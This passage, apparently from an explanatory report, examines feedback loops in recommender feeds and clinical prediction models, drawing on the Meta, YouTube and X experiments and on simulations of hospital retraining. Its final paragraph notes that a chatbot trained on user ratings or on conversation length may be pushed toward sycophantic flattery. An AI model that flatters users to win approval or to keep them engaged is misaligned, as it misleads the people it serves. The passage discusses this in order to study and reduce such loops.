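| Simulation | What a loop would do under stated assumptions | Time to build the model and fit it to real data | Anything the modeller left out |
| Automated accounts | How a recommender responds to a known pattern of behaviour | Many accounts, which the platform may block | How people respond |
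| Random groups shielded from the model | The model's effect on individual users | Months of possibly worse service for some users | Effects that pass through other people, creators or a shared model |
| Whole networks, platforms or regions | The combined effect, including interactions between people | Very large samples and close coordination | Small effects, and anything that crosses the boundary |

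Pedreschi and colleagues call for data from every round on what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the developer retrained the model on those reactions, so logs of clicks alone are not enough. Outsiders usually don't know how often a platform retrains its model. A developer who has not stored old recommendations may be unable to reconstruct them, so it is best to start logging before anyone suspects a problem.

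Researchers can switch off the feedback in a simulation, as in the PredPol test on randomly scattered crimes, but the result depends on what the simulation includes. Dean and colleagues note that most simulators used to train recommenders treat the available content as fixed, so they leave out the loop through creators described earlier.

An automated account watches or clicks according to a script. The YouTube Shorts experiment described earlier used such accounts to test how watch time affects later recommendations. Since the researchers control everything the accounts do, this is a good way to test the link from behaviour to output. It can't test the link from output back to behaviour, because a script has no opinions or tastes for the recommendations to change.

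A platform can also keep a random group of real users away from the model's influence. These users live through the same elections and holidays as other users, so a lasting difference between the two groups points to the model. After Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept nearly two million accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Pedreschi and colleagues describe the resulting study, in which Huszár and others found that personalised ranking amplified political messages and helped mainstream right-wing parties more than left-wing ones.

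To measure a loop that runs through retraining, the developer has to not only shield users but also keep the two groups' data apart, train one copy of the model on each group's data, and compare the copies. If a single model learns from both groups, behaviour that it caused in one group will affect what it recommends to the other.

People also influence each other, and a study that randomly assigns individuals does not account for this influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning whole networks or communities instead, as platforms have long done in some of their own product tests. This requires many more participants for the same precision. Suppose a platform assigns 200 communities of 5,000 people each. If just 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome lies between communities, the million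 participants provide only about as much information as 20,000 people assigned individually.

Researchers can sometimes make a regional comparison without running an experiment. For example, Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so researchers could compare students' mental health at colleges with and without it. But the company chose the order, and the early colleges may have differed from the late ones in other ways.

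### Estimating strength from three successive models

A developer with good logs can estimate a loop's strength from just three versions of a model. The method comes from Hardt and uses the retraining rule explained earlier, in which average watch time is a stable signal $\alpha f^*$ plus the feedback $\beta$ times the current prediction. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are successive predictions for one video and $\delta$ is the regularisation penalty, then

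$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{f_3-f_2}{f_2-f_1}$$

The stable signal adds the same amount in every round, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one prediction from the next. Any difference in size between the first change and the second therefore comes from the feedback.

Suppose there is no penalty and the predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75 minutes. The changes are 0.5 and 0.25, so $\beta$ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The stable signal is the second prediction minus the part that came from the first, or 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The stable point is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes. The developer can calculate this straight away, whereas it would take four more rounds of retraining to get within 1 per cent of it.

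The estimate fails if the environment changes between rounds. Suppose the predictions have no influence, but a holiday season raises people's interest in the video from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75 minutes. The developer sees the same three numbers and again calculates a feedback of 0.5, although the true value is zero. Outside changes can also make a real loop look stronger than it is. If feedback is 0.5 and the stable signal rises from 1 to 1.25 before the last round, the predictions are 1, 1.5 and 2. The estimate is 1, which implies that no stable point exists.

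Random error is also a problem, especially once the system has settled. A prediction that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like a correction. If the true feedback is 0.5 and only new sampling errors still move the predictions, the calculation gives about −0.25 when averaged over many videos, so a reinforcing loop looks like a balancing one. The method works best soon after a large change, when the predictions are still moving much more than sampling errors alone would move them.

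If feedback differs between videos, the developer can calculate the ratio separately for each video, but each estimate then uses less data and has a larger random error.

Randomly changing some predictions separates the effect of feedback from outside causes. Suppose the platform raises its predictions for a random half of its videos by 0.2 minutes before ranking them. If people then watch those videos 0.1 minutes longer than the others, the feedback is about 0.5. A holiday wouldn't distort this estimate, because it affects both halves. But the estimate can mislead because videos compete for attention. If the promoted videos gained 0.05 minutes and the others lost 0.05, the estimate would still be 0.5, but raising every prediction at once would not change how long people watch.

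### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The best-known field experiments on ranked feeds took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta ran them with outside academics, who randomly assigned consenting users to altered feeds for three months.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) kept Facebook's ranking but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down for 23,377 people. A third experiment, summarised by Princeton SPIA (2023), removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds.

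| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological order | Much less time on the platforms, more political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% of views came from like-minded sources, against 53.7% in the control group | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news and less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |

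These null results are quite precise. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on any of their eight measures of political attitudes. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers differ. On a scale where most people score between 30 and 70, 0.12 standard deviations is roughly one point.

The experiments provide less evidence about the loop itself, because political attitudes may not be part of it. A ranker that learns from clicks can respond to a change in clicking even if nobody's opinions have changed, and the experiments did change what people clicked on. To test that loop, researchers would have to restore the normal ranking for everyone and check whether the two groups then received different recommendations.

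Nyhan and colleagues found a balancing response. People saw fewer like-minded posts and engaged with fewer of them in total, but they reacted to a larger share of those they saw. A ranker that uses reactions as a sign of interest would tend to move such posts back up. The experiment kept them ranked lower throughout, so it did not show how much of the reduction the ranker would have reversed.

Random assignment protects a study against events that affect both groups, but not against a change to one group's treatment partway through. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking during that experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate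 data set, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

If that whole drop came from the emergency changes and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their dates do not match exactly. An evaluator should ask for a dated list of changes to the system, including any in the control group. The public still does not know when Meta made most of the 63 changes.

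### Automated accounts and experiments on YouTube

Studies of YouTube with automated accounts seem to conflict. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts on political videos and found that YouTube's recommendations matched the accounts' politics, especially for right-leaning accounts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) found that following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than real people's own choices did.

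The difference comes largely from what each study compared. In the 2024 study, each automated account first repeated a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the videos that person went on to choose, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most of it. Recommendations can therefore lean towards a viewer's politics, but less strongly than the viewer's own choices do. For partisan content, the recommender seems to feed back only part of the viewer's existing preference.

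Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long past viewing affects recommendations. When the accounts switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting their partisan past after roughly 30 videos, whatever their history. The homepage changed more slowly. A developer can use these results to estimate how quickly the recommender's side of the loop can reverse, but a person who had spent years on partisan videos might not switch to moderate ones.

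Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the human side of the loop by building a video site that looked like YouTube and contained real YouTube videos. They gave participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The exposure was short, so this is evidence against a quick change of opinion but much weaker evidence against a gradual one.

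### X's feed

Experiments on X have found effects on attitudes that the Meta experiments did not. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without X's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For one week, the extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more, while control groups kept their normal feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

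On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each effect equals about three years of change in American society at the recent rate.

The study tests how the feed affects attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues also describe the loop that many people suspect, in which users engage with posts that fit their politics and the algorithm then shows them more. Their evidence on the link from attitudes back to the feed is mixed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. A ranker that rewards engagement would therefore promote political posts, including hostile ones, but these data give no sign that it would favour hostile posts over moderate ones.

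*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended this approach to Facebook, X and Reddit, using a browser extension to test five alternative ranking methods. It found significant effects on three of ten main outcomes: polarisation, users' experience of the platforms and time spent on them. The earlier result on X was therefore probably not specific to one platform or one way of reordering posts.

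### Whether switching off undoes switching on

If a loop has changed people or their surroundings in a lasting way, removing the algorithm will not return them to their original state. Researchers call this hysteresis. Testing for it requires changing the system in both directions, and ethical concerns often rule out one of them. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, chose to reduce like-minded posts because they had ethical concerns about increasing them.

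In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

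| | Switched on | Switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No effect | No effect |

The figures are differences from people who kept their original feed, in standard deviations. If switching the ranked feed on and off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates in each row would add up to zero. For political views they add up to 0.14, nearly three times the standard error implied by the published figures. A small sample doesn't explain the missing effect of switching off, since about three times as many participants started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

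Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Among participants who switched the algorithm on, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feed can still show posts from accounts the algorithm recommended.

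This comes close to measuring one full trip around a loop. The algorithm's output changed whom people followed, and that changed what they would see later. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, switching the algorithm on raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds by 9 percentage points. The study did not show that the new accounts led the algorithm to recommend still more of the same kind, which would have to happen for the loop to keep growing.

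The main doubt is whether the groups are comparable. The people who could switch the algorithm on had earlier chosen to turn it off, and they may differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they cannot rule out a difference in personality. Turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people would remove this doubt.

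In Piccardi and colleagues' study, one group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23 per cent more, yet both effects were about two degrees, in opposite directions. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a stronger effect than removing them. The margins of error are too wide to establish this, and the added posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed in kind from those removed. The study was also too short to show whether either effect would persist.

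### Why measured effects are smaller than simulated ones

Simulated loops often end in extreme states, as when the interests of the two groups of users moved to opposite ends of the scale. Field experiments usually find small effects or none. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, notes that the Meta experiments did not produce the predicted reductions in polarisation, and calls for simulations that predict better. The gap has several possible explanations, and not all of them imply that the simulations are wrong.

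**Short trials** measure only the first few trips round a loop. Suppose a change to a feed adds one unit to some outcome every month, and the loop carries over 90 per cent of the total to the next month. After three months the outcome has risen by 2.7 units, out of an eventual 10. If the loop carries over 50 per cent, it has risen by 1.75 out of an eventual 2. A three-month trial therefore misses most of the effect only if the loop is strong or slow, and anyone who blames a null result on the trial's length is assuming that the loop is one or the other.

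Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly users in the United States, so Facebook's models kept learning from everyone else and creators had no reason to change what they posted. The experiment could therefore measure a loop between a user and that user's feed, but not one that passes through the supply of posts.

**Interference** between users can hide an effect by making the two groups more alike. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends shared from their ranked feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a rare case where researchers measured the indirect effect. Facebook showed some users a message about voting that included how many other people had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends, so a study that counted only the direct effect would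 have missed more than 80% of the extra votes.

Interference can make effects look smaller, but it can also make a loop appear where there is none, as it did in the earlier example of videos competing for attention.

Balancing responses can also reduce an effect that would otherwise be large. Besides reacting more often to the like-minded posts that remained, people can look elsewhere for what they are missing. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants with chronological feeds spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube. A simulation that leaves out these responses overstates the effect in the real system.

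**Simulations may overestimate how much a system influences people**, and when a loop is strong, even a small overestimate can greatly change the prediction. A loop that returns 80 per cent of each change multiplies the original change by 5 in the long run. At 90 per cent the multiplier is 10, at 95 per cent it is 20, and at 100 per cent or more the change grows without limit. A modeller who slightly overestimates how often people follow recommendations can therefore predict a runaway loop when the real one would soon level off.

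The effect may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used records of real behaviour to simulate a switch from a ranked to a chronological feed. Engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months. If real platforms behave this way, a trial of a few weeks could find either a rise or a fall, depending on when it took place.

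### Weak loops, or trials that miss them

Meta took the 2020 results as evidence that its platforms have little political effect. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research finding little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The precision of the null results supports this claim, as does some independent work. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties in either direction, and the YouTube studies suggest that viewers' own preferences drive much of what they watch.

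Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such trials would probably miss even a large effect. They compare the trials to asking experienced users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Facebook had been running for 16 years by the time of the 2020 experiments, so the participants' opinions and lists of friends had already formed.

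Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the Meta project, were more cautious than Clegg. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they say that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change people's political attitudes, and that they do not know why. They mention the length of the trial, the age of the platforms and people's other sources of information as possible reasons. The first two would fit a strong loop that the trial missed, and the third would fit a weak loop.

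The Meta experiments are good evidence of what would happen to people's attitudes if a platform changed a few users' feeds for three months, but poor evidence of what ranked feeds did to those attitudes in the years before. The results from X make lasting change more plausible because they include an asymmetry and a possible mechanism for it. But they come from one platform in one summer, and the effect was about 0.12 standard deviations, roughly the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook for somewhat different attitudes.

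Critics of the trials also have to avoid explaining away every null result. Reasons why a trial might miss a loop are not evidence that the loop exists, and a claim is not much use to a regulator or a developer if no result could count against it. A fairer test would assign whole communities of new users to a ranked or a chronological feed, follow them for a year or more, and then switch half of the ranked communities to the chronological feed. The communities should stay similar throughout if the loop is weak, but drift apart and stay apart after the switch if it is strong and lasting. New users are getting hard to find, though, because nearly five billion people already use social media.

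## Deciding whether a loop does good or harm

Measuring a loop shows how strongly it amplifies or counteracts a change, but not whether anyone should want that change. The loop's sign does not settle this either, so an assessor has to ask five things:

1. Which quantity does the loop amplify or hold steady? It may not be the one people care about. Hospital records count deaths, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how many patients would die with it and how many without it.
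2. Who gains and who loses? *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tested a model that flags the 20 per cent of hospital visits with the highest predicted risk. When the model gained laboratory results, it caught more of the admitted patients who had them. Among admitted patients without them, the share it caught fell by 72 to 80 per cent in every racial group. For those on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, it fell from 6.3 to 0.7 per cent. This was a single update, not a loop, but a loop can hide losses in the same way.
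3. At what level does the loop settle? A balancing loop can hold deaths at 5 in 100 patients or at 25 in 100.
4. Over what period does the assessment run? *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of care after severe brain injury, cites a study of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale. Six months after the injury, 14.5 per cent of them had a favourable outcome. An assessment that stopped after a week could miss these recoveries.
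5. Can the people affected change the loop? An unconscious patient cannot object to a prediction, and the family can ask for a second opinion only if someone tells them that a model influenced the decision.

Medical prediction supplies a case for every combination of sign and value:

| Loop | Effect | Case | What would move it to another row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing | Beneficial | A hospital gives a new, scarce treatment to patients with good predicted survival. More of them live, and the retrained model predicts even better survival for them. | It becomes harmful if the hospital pays for the treatment by cutting care that was keeping other patients alive. |
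| Reinforcing | Harmful | A cancer centre stops treating patients with poor predicted survival. More of them die, and the retrained model predicts even worse survival for them. | It becomes balancing and beneficial if the treatment was shortening these patients' lives, because they then do better than the model predicted. |
| Balancing | Beneficial | A ward rescores its patients every few hours. A rising risk brings extra care, which lowers the risk. | It becomes harmful if staff take the lower score as a reason to stop care that the patient still needs. |
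| Balancing | Harmful | A hospital retrains a model on records in which its warnings prevented deaths. Predicted risk falls, warnings stop and deaths rise again. | It becomes beneficial if the new model estimates the risk that patients would face without the extra care. |

### When a prediction makes itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, because the treatment has side effects and many of its patients are close to death. It decides to treat only the patients who are most likely to live another six months, and it builds a model that predicts this from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to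 die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helps, and those who still get it do not benefit.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive that long, but only 30 with fast-growing tumours do, so 20 more people die within six months.

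The model now looks better by the AUC (also written AUROC), the measure medical researchers usually use to judge such models. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. If the centre retrains the model, it will predict 30 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, which seems to justify withholding treatment.

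Doctors' own predictions can have the same effect. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (63.8 per cent) had some chance of recovery. Nobody can check that opinion, and the chance may have been small. But the hospital records list all 1,431 simply as deaths. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* warns that a model trained on such records may learn when doctors stopped treatment as well as how ill the patients were.

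Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a hospital repeatedly retraining a model that predicts whether patients will die. They used records of 31,269 intensive care stays, in which about one patient in ten died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the record from survival to death. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the cycle.

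Initially, the model wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of the patients who would survive. When doctors trusted it fully, this false positive rate rose with each update, while the AUC stayed about the same. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, which barely changed. But the threshold for predicting death moved, so the model wrongly predicted death for more and more patients who could have lived. After every update, the researchers reset this threshold to give a 20 per cent false positive rate on the accumulated records. A hospital doing the same would think it had the problem under control, because its records now listed many of the false alarms as correct predictions.

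In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, the false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only part of the time. This is a practical reason to ask whether the people in a loop can overrule the model. Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. It assumes that every patient whom the doctor wrongly gives up on dies, and real treatment decisions are rarely so absolute.

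### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A self-defeating prediction leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. For example, a model flags a patient as being in danger, staff act on the warning and the patient recovers. The record then shows a patient who had the signs of danger but came to no harm. If the hospital retrains on such records without noting what staff did, the new model underestimates the danger those signs indicate.

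Suppose 40 of every 100 high-risk patients die without preventive care and 20 die with it. The hospital provides this care when the predicted risk is at least 25 per cent. The first model predicts 40 per cent, so the patients get the care and 20 die. A model retrained only on these patients predicts 20 per cent, so the next 100 get no preventive care and 40 die. A model retrained on those 100 predicts 40 per cent again. Deaths alternate between 20 and 40 and average 30, although they would have stayed at 20 if the hospital had kept the first model. If the hospital retrains on all its past records, the predicted risk stays near the 25 per cent cutoff and deaths average about 25.

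Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tested this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In one simulation they split intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model in one period to predict death, and let it influence care in the next. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented a death, then retrained the model on the altered records. Each time, they set the model to catch 90 per cent of deaths.

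At the lowest rate, where 5 per cent of correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 44 to 27 per cent, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, one retraining reduced specificity by between 9 and 39 per cent of its original value.

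Successful warnings may not be the main cause of this loss, though. The simulation also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe would die because staff neglected them. If one patient in ten would otherwise die and 5 per cent of correct warnings work, then among 1,000 patients the warnings prevent four or five deaths and neglect adds about four. The added deaths are especially hard to predict because those patients looked safe. Neglect would also explain why specificity fell only a little further when more warnings worked. Average specificity over all the retrainings was 60 per cent when the model had no influence on care, 48 per cent when 5 per cent of correct warnings worked, and 41 per cent when half of them did.

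The damage can spread to other models. In a second simulation, warnings from a model that predicted kidney injury prevented some of the deaths that the injury would have caused. A new model for predicting death then learned from the records that included these prevented deaths. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, the new model's specificity was 54 per cent instead of 63. Its developers might not have known that the kidney model existed.

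Retraining can also help hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a simulation in which retrained models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did better than unchanged ones after events such as COVID-19. Using the same data with and without feedback, Adam and colleagues found that a model updated every year did much better than one not updated since 1997 when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. Before retraining, a hospital therefore needs to know whether its patients have changed or its own model has changed what happens to them.

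### Why accuracy after deployment misleads

The AUC rises when a model's predictions come true because of harmful decisions, and it can fall when acting on the model's warnings saves lives. Neither a rise nor a fall reliably shows whether the loop does good or harm. The table shows four ways to use a prediction, with 100 patients in each of two groups. The second row is the radiotherapy example, and the third is the first round of the preventive care example, with a low-risk group added.

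| What the hospital does | Deaths in the group whose care changes | Deaths in the other group | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a new treatment to patients with good predicted survival | 50 → 30 | 70 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Withdraws a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival | 50 → 70 | 40 | 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Gives new preventive care to high-risk patients | 40 → 20 | 10 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
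| Withdraws preventive care from low-risk patients | 10 → 20 | 40 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

The AUC rises in the first two rows because the groups' death rates move apart, and falls in the last two because they move closer together. In each pair, one policy saves lives and the other causes more deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an assessor can tell the two policies apart by also finding out who was treated beforehand. If everyone was, the patients whose outcomes changed must have lost the treatment, and if nobody was, they must have gained it.

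This rule applies only if the model divides patients into two groups, the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody ran a proper trial first.

Calibration, another common measure, has a different weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, under similar conditions, that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either did not change patients' treatment or changed it without affecting their outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign that the model is affecting outcomes, for better or worse. Retraining removes this sign in both cases, because it fits the new model to the new death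 rates.

Even a randomised trial can give a wrong estimate of a model's accuracy if analysts average the results from treated and untreated patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) examines trials that give a preventive treatment to a random half of patients. The untreated half gives an unbiased measure of how well a model predicts risk without treatment. Averaging across both halves biases that measure and can lead a hospital to pick the wrong model. By the paper's formula, the average is lower for a model that gives its highest risk scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most, because the treatment prevents the outcome in those patients. The hospital could therefore reject the model that would have been most useful for deciding whom to treat.

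The surest way to find out whether a model helps patients is to compare their outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors get access to the model, then comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. The American and European regulatory guidance that van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed concentrates instead on monitoring how well models predict.

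Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that can run before anyone trains a model. It assigns predictions to people at random and checks whether outcomes differ between those who got a "yes" and those who got a "no". If the outcome rates in the two groups are $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, and $m$ is the average of the two, the minimum number of people in each group is

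$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

for the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a difference between 40 and 20 per cent takes about 41 people per group, but a difference between 11 and 10 per cent takes about 7,200. A test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time, and roughly doubling it would give an 80 per cent chance of success. A weak effect on a rare disease may therefore be impossible to detect. In hospitals the method also has an obvious ethical problem, because a random prediction of death could cost a patient their treatment.

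### Balancing loops that do harm

The loop in the preventive care example has one minus link, so it resists any change in the death rate. Higher predicted risk leads to more care, more care leads to fewer deaths, and fewer deaths lead to lower predicted risk. If patients arrive sicker than before, the loop brings them more care and holds deaths down. But if care improves, the loop reduces the amount of care and pushes deaths back up, which works against a hospital trying to lower the death rate.

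This can happen without retraining if people make the same error as the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a pandemic forecast that leads a government to limit the spread of a virus. The predicted deaths do not occur, so the public may think the forecast was wrong and trust the next one less. If fewer people then take precautions, infections rise towards the level the first forecast helped prevent.

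A balancing loop can also hold a system steady at an unfair target. Suppose two clinics have equally many patients who need home visits, but clinic B has always had only 30 per cent of the nurses' time. Scheduling software treats any departure from past shares as an error and removes half of it each month. After a local campaign, B's share rises to 40 per cent, but over the next three months it drops to 35, 32.5 and 31.3 per cent. The software is working as designed and its results almost match its target, so an audit would find the unfairness only by comparing the target with patients' needs.

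Sometimes the target is reasonable but covers only a total. A hospital with few staff may raise its alert threshold when alerts become too frequent. This keeps the total number of alerts steady, but not the number for each kind of patient. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* tested a version that left the order of patients without laboratory results unchanged. It still caught only 7.3 per cent of the admitted patients in that group, because patients with results had moved above them on a list of fixed length.

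A reinforcing loop can keep a level bad for years, just as a balancing loop can. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that excludes patients with less than a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If ECMO improves and could now save many of these patients, their recorded survival stays low because none of them get it. This is a reinforcing loop stuck at a bad stable point. The two kinds of loop respond differently to a temporary intervention. If doctors treated a large group of the excluded patients and many survived, the next model could predict better survival, and the improvement might then sustain itself. In Clinic B's balancing loop, the extra visits disappear after every campaign until someone changes the target.

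### Whose judgement the answer depends on

The cancer centre in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example chose to predict survival at six months. But palliative radiotherapy is mainly meant to relieve symptoms. Some patients might accept a shorter life with less pain, and others a lot of discomfort for a few more weeks, so the same loop could look harmful to one patient and acceptable to another. When the things being traded off matter to one person, the assessment should rest on that person's judgement, or on what the family knows of it, rather than on whichever outcome was easiest to find in the records.

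Scarce treatment raises a different problem. Suppose a hospital has one ECMO machine and two patients who may both reasonably want it, one with an 8 per cent chance of survival and the other with a 60 per cent chance. Giving it to the second patient saves more lives on average, but a rule that always does this gives patients like the first no chance of getting the machine, and produces no data that could show when the rule has become outdated. Neither patient can settle this fairly, and a developer who sets the cutoff in code has no special authority to do so. The decision should rest with a body that answers to both kinds of patient, such as a hospital board or a health ministry.

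Researchers also disagree about whether predictions should be used to influence outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes two views that Khosrowi has examined. One is that a prediction's influence can be useful and should be directed towards good outcomes. The other is that modellers should correct for this influence so that predictions stay accurate. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because under the first, values can distort a forecast so much that nobody should believe it, and the second can sacrifice real benefits. A hospital can reduce the conflict by separating the two aims. It can use a model to estimate as accurately as possible what would happen with and without treatment, and people can then decide openly which result they prefer.

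*When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that a firm with enough influence over people's behaviour can use predictions to steer them towards whatever is most profitable. If such a firm reports that a loop is beneficial because users spend more time or money, it is judging the loop by its own gain. An outside assessor should ask users, including those who have left, whether they benefit. The assessor's report should state which outcome the verdict is based on and who chose that outcome.

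## Weakening harmful loops and building corrective ones

A developer who finds a harmful loop can remove one of its links, weaken a link, bring in information from outside the loop, or add an opposing balancing loop. It usually makes sense to consider the options in that order, because each depends on more working parts than the one before. A removed link needs no upkeep, while a balancing loop needs measurements and people who act on them for as long as the system runs. Meadows similarly advises, for systems in general, slowing a reinforcing loop before strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it.

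| Option | What speaks for it | What it costs | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the link | It ends the loop, however strong the loop was | Any useful information the link carried | The same pattern returns through another signal |
| Weaken the link | It keeps some of the information and can bring the gain below one | Slower learning, and the loop still runs | Small changes still grow from round to round |
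| Add outside information | It exposes errors that the loop hides | Worse service for some users, or the price of independent checks | The outside data begin to repeat the model's own errors |
| Add a balancing loop | It can respond to problems that nobody foresaw | Permanent staff and measurement | Alarms lead to no change, or the measure improves and the harm doesn't |

### Removing a link or limiting a signal

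A chatbot developer who worries about sycophancy could stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User approval would then no longer directly raise the reward, but the developer would also lose useful complaints, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the developer rewards long conversations instead, training may still reinforce flattery because it can keep users talking.

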